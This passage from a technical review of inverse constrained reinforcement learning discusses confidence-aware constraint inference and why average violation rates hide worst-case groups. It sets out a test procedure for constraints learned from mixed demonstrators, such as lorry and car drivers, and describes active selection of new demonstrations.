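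These maze and robot tests each had one predefined constraint, so they don't show how ExICL handles demonstrators who follow different constraints. It might still be useful there, because a candidate passes when its trajectory matches any one expert's. A set learned from pooled traffic could therefore include one constraint that reproduces a lorry trip and another that reproduces a car trip. But the updates still average over all the experts, and the set wouldn't show which candidate belonged to which vehicle.

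### Confidence-aware constraint inference

CA-ICRL, a method by Subramanian and colleagues, returns a single constraint whose strictness depends on how confident the user wants to be. They explain it with a lane change. Let φ be the share of people who would judge a particular manoeuvre safe. With few demonstrations, φ is uncertain, so the method represents it by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. It then uses a cautious value from the lower end of the distribution. At 90% confidence, this is the value that φ exceeds with 90% probability.

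A neural network compares the manoeuvre with every demonstration and converts the similarities into fractional counts for and against it. If the counts amount to four demonstrations in favour and none against, the 90% value is 0.1^(1/5), or 0.63. With nineteen in favour and none against, it is 0.1^(1/20), or 0.89. More evidence in favour therefore loosens the constraint at the same confidence level. Lowering the confidence level to 70% also loosens it, raising the value for four demonstrations to 0.79. The method trains the network by using the cautious value in place of φ in the usual likelihood.

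Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks, with 50 repetitions. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except Biased Pendulum, where all the methods performed poorly. On Blocked Walker at 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations led to higher reward. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

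The confidence level is the chance that an inferred constraint is strict enough, not the share of trips on which a policy will follow the rule. If three of ten constraints inferred at 70% confidence are too lax, the policies trained with those three might break the rule on every trip while the other seven never break it. The average violation rate would be 30%, but anyone who deployed one of the three would get a policy with a rate of 100%. Subramanian and colleagues state that the method can't guarantee zero violations and that it assumes infallible experts.

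The motorway recordings contain real drivers with different preferences, but the tests used the same limits for every policy, a gap of at least 20 metres in one task and a speed of at most 40 m/s in the other. So CA-ICRL hasn't had a proper test on mixed constraints either.

The confidence level protects against having too few demonstrations, but not against combining demonstrations from two groups who follow different rules. If 60 out of 100 counts favour a manoeuvre, the cautious value at 90% confidence is about 0.54. With 6,000 out of 10,000, it is 0.59. More data brings it closer to 0.6, which is the share of people who approve and not the rule of either group.

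### Why an average violation rate misleads

Whichever constraint the analyst chooses, a single overall score can hide its worst failure. Suppose a system breaks the relevant rule on 2% of trips for 90% of its users and on 60% of trips for the rest. The average is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

A system that broke the rule on 9% of trips for everyone would look worse by this measure, although it would be far safer for the smaller group. The average also depends on who uses the system. If the smaller group shrinks to 5% of users, the figure falls to 4.9% even though the system treats everyone the same as before. Test trips drawn in the same proportions as the training data have the same bias.

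### A test procedure

These five checks cover the main ways a constraint learned from mixed demonstrators can go wrong. They require many refits, so it makes sense to start with a small simulator or a subset of the trips.

1. Train a policy under the proposed constraint. Report its violation rate, its return and how often it completes the task, separately for each type.
2. Leave out one demonstrator at a time, refit the constraint, and record what changes and how often the missing person breaks the new version.
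3. Refit with the types in other proportions, such as 20/80, 50/50 and 80/20.
4. Refit with one type fewer and one or two more.
5. List the prohibitions in places that nobody visited, and collect evidence about those that would affect the new system.

The results for each type should include return and task completion because a policy can avoid violations by doing very little. On a maze called Wide, Zhang and colleagues found that an imitation method, IQ-Learn, broke the constraint in 0.1% of time steps but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points. Their own method broke it in 8.5% of steps and reached the goal from about 18. They also ran a planner that knew the true obstacles, and it still broke the constraint in 3.2% of steps because its controller cut corners in the maze. Such a comparison shows how many violations come from the controller rather than the learned constraint.

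Violation rates per time step look smaller than rates per trip. If a trip has 200 steps and each violation lasts for one step, a per-step rate of 0.1% could mean violations on 20% of trips.

Small groups need enough test trips of their own. In a random test set of 1,000 trips, a group with a 2% share has about 20. If none of them contains a violation, the group's true violation rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 trips and no violations, that upper limit is 3%.

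A more basic difficulty is that measuring the violation rate requires knowing the true constraint, which is what the analyst is trying to find. This isn't a problem in a simulator with a known rule. With real drivers, held-out trips can show that a constraint is too strict, because people break it in their ordinary driving, but not that it is too lax, since a constraint that forbids nothing would always pass. To check for that, the analyst needs people of the relevant type to watch the policy's own trips and mark anything they would refuse to do.

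### What a changed constraint means

Refitting the constraint without each demonstrator in turn shows how much the result depends on one person. If a bus lane becomes forbidden when one driver is left out, that driver supplied all the evidence that the lane is allowed. The driver may have an exemption, may have made a mistake, or may be the only person who had a reason to go there. A budget changes less. Suppose five drivers make equal numbers of trips, and three of them spend 30 seconds per trip at close range while the other two spend none. The fitted budget is 18 seconds per trip, and it becomes 15 without one of the three or 22.5 without one of the two.

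This check misses anything that two people support equally well. If two taxi drivers use the bus lane, leaving out either one changes nothing, so it also helps to leave out a whole type of person at once, such as all taxi drivers.

If a constraint changes when the proportions change, it is probably an average, as with the following-distance budget that rose from 18 to 27 seconds. To rule out chance, the analyst should also draw several random samples at the original proportions and measure how much the constraint varies among them. A larger change than that still doesn't prove that people have different rules, because hurried drivers and sightseers can share a limit and use different amounts of it.

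A stable constraint does not prove that the demonstrators follow the same rules, because a hard constraint that one type of demonstrator has erased stays erased as long as that type's share of the demonstrations is above zero.

When changing the number of types, the analyst should look at the group with the worst results, because an extra type can help a small group while hardly affecting the overall score. It also helps to compare the new groups with a random split. Suppose dividing the lorries into two groups gives two constraints that disagree on 8% of the map. If dividing the same trips at random into groups of the same sizes also gives about 8%, the new groups probably don't have different rules. If the random split gives 1%, the difference is real, though it could reflect skill or goals rather than different rules.

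Qiao and colleagues' scrambled-label test uses random errors, but testing how well the sorting handles errors requires realistic ones. Moving the slowest 20% of car trips into the lorry group and refitting would be a harder and more relevant test.

### Places that nobody visited

Checking a constraint against existing trips can't settle whether places nobody visited are allowed. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) analyses which part of a constraint safe demonstrations can reveal, and its method guarantees only a subset of the true forbidden region. Methods that go beyond that guarantee may forbid places that are allowed, as MOCI did with some unvisited tiles, or fail to forbid a real hazard.

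Most of these places don't matter for a particular system. To find those that do, the analyst can train one policy with the proposed constraint and another without the prohibitions on unvisited places. If both take the same routes, the doubtful prohibitions don't affect this task. Where the routes differ, someone should check the place before accepting or removing the prohibition. Someone should also check any unvisited place that the constraint permits and the new policy enters, because a missing prohibition there could cause an accident.

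New demonstrations are more informative if the analyst chooses the journeys. The algorithm that Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, propose does this in five steps:

1. Find the points where demonstrators seem to have pressed right up against a limit, and fit a probabilistic model of the constraint to them.
2. Draw several plausible boundaries from the model.
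3. On each boundary, find the point about which the model is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted route would probably touch the boundary near that point.
5. Request a demonstration of this journey, add it to the data and repeat.

With a simulated wheeled vehicle and three different sets of obstacles, the algorithm correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of the test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choices of start and goal. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. The improvement was greatest near the edges of obstacles, where a policy designed to save time tends to take the vehicle.

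The demonstrations in these tests were solutions to an optimisation problem with a single constraint, so they included no novices and no disagreement about the rules. The requested journeys may also start or end somewhere unsafe. A starting point or goal was usually accepted if the model gave it at least a 55% probability of being safe, and for some starting points 30% was enough. A human demonstrator should therefore be free to refuse a journey.

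With several types, the analyst should also request the journey from someone of the same type as the new system, because a car driver's route past a weak bridge is little evidence of whether a lorry may cross it. If the budget allows, the analyst could ask a lorry driver and a car driver to make the same journey, with the same goal and under the same conditions. If their routes differed, that would be much better evidence of different rules than differences between routes in a pool where lorries and cars were going to different places.
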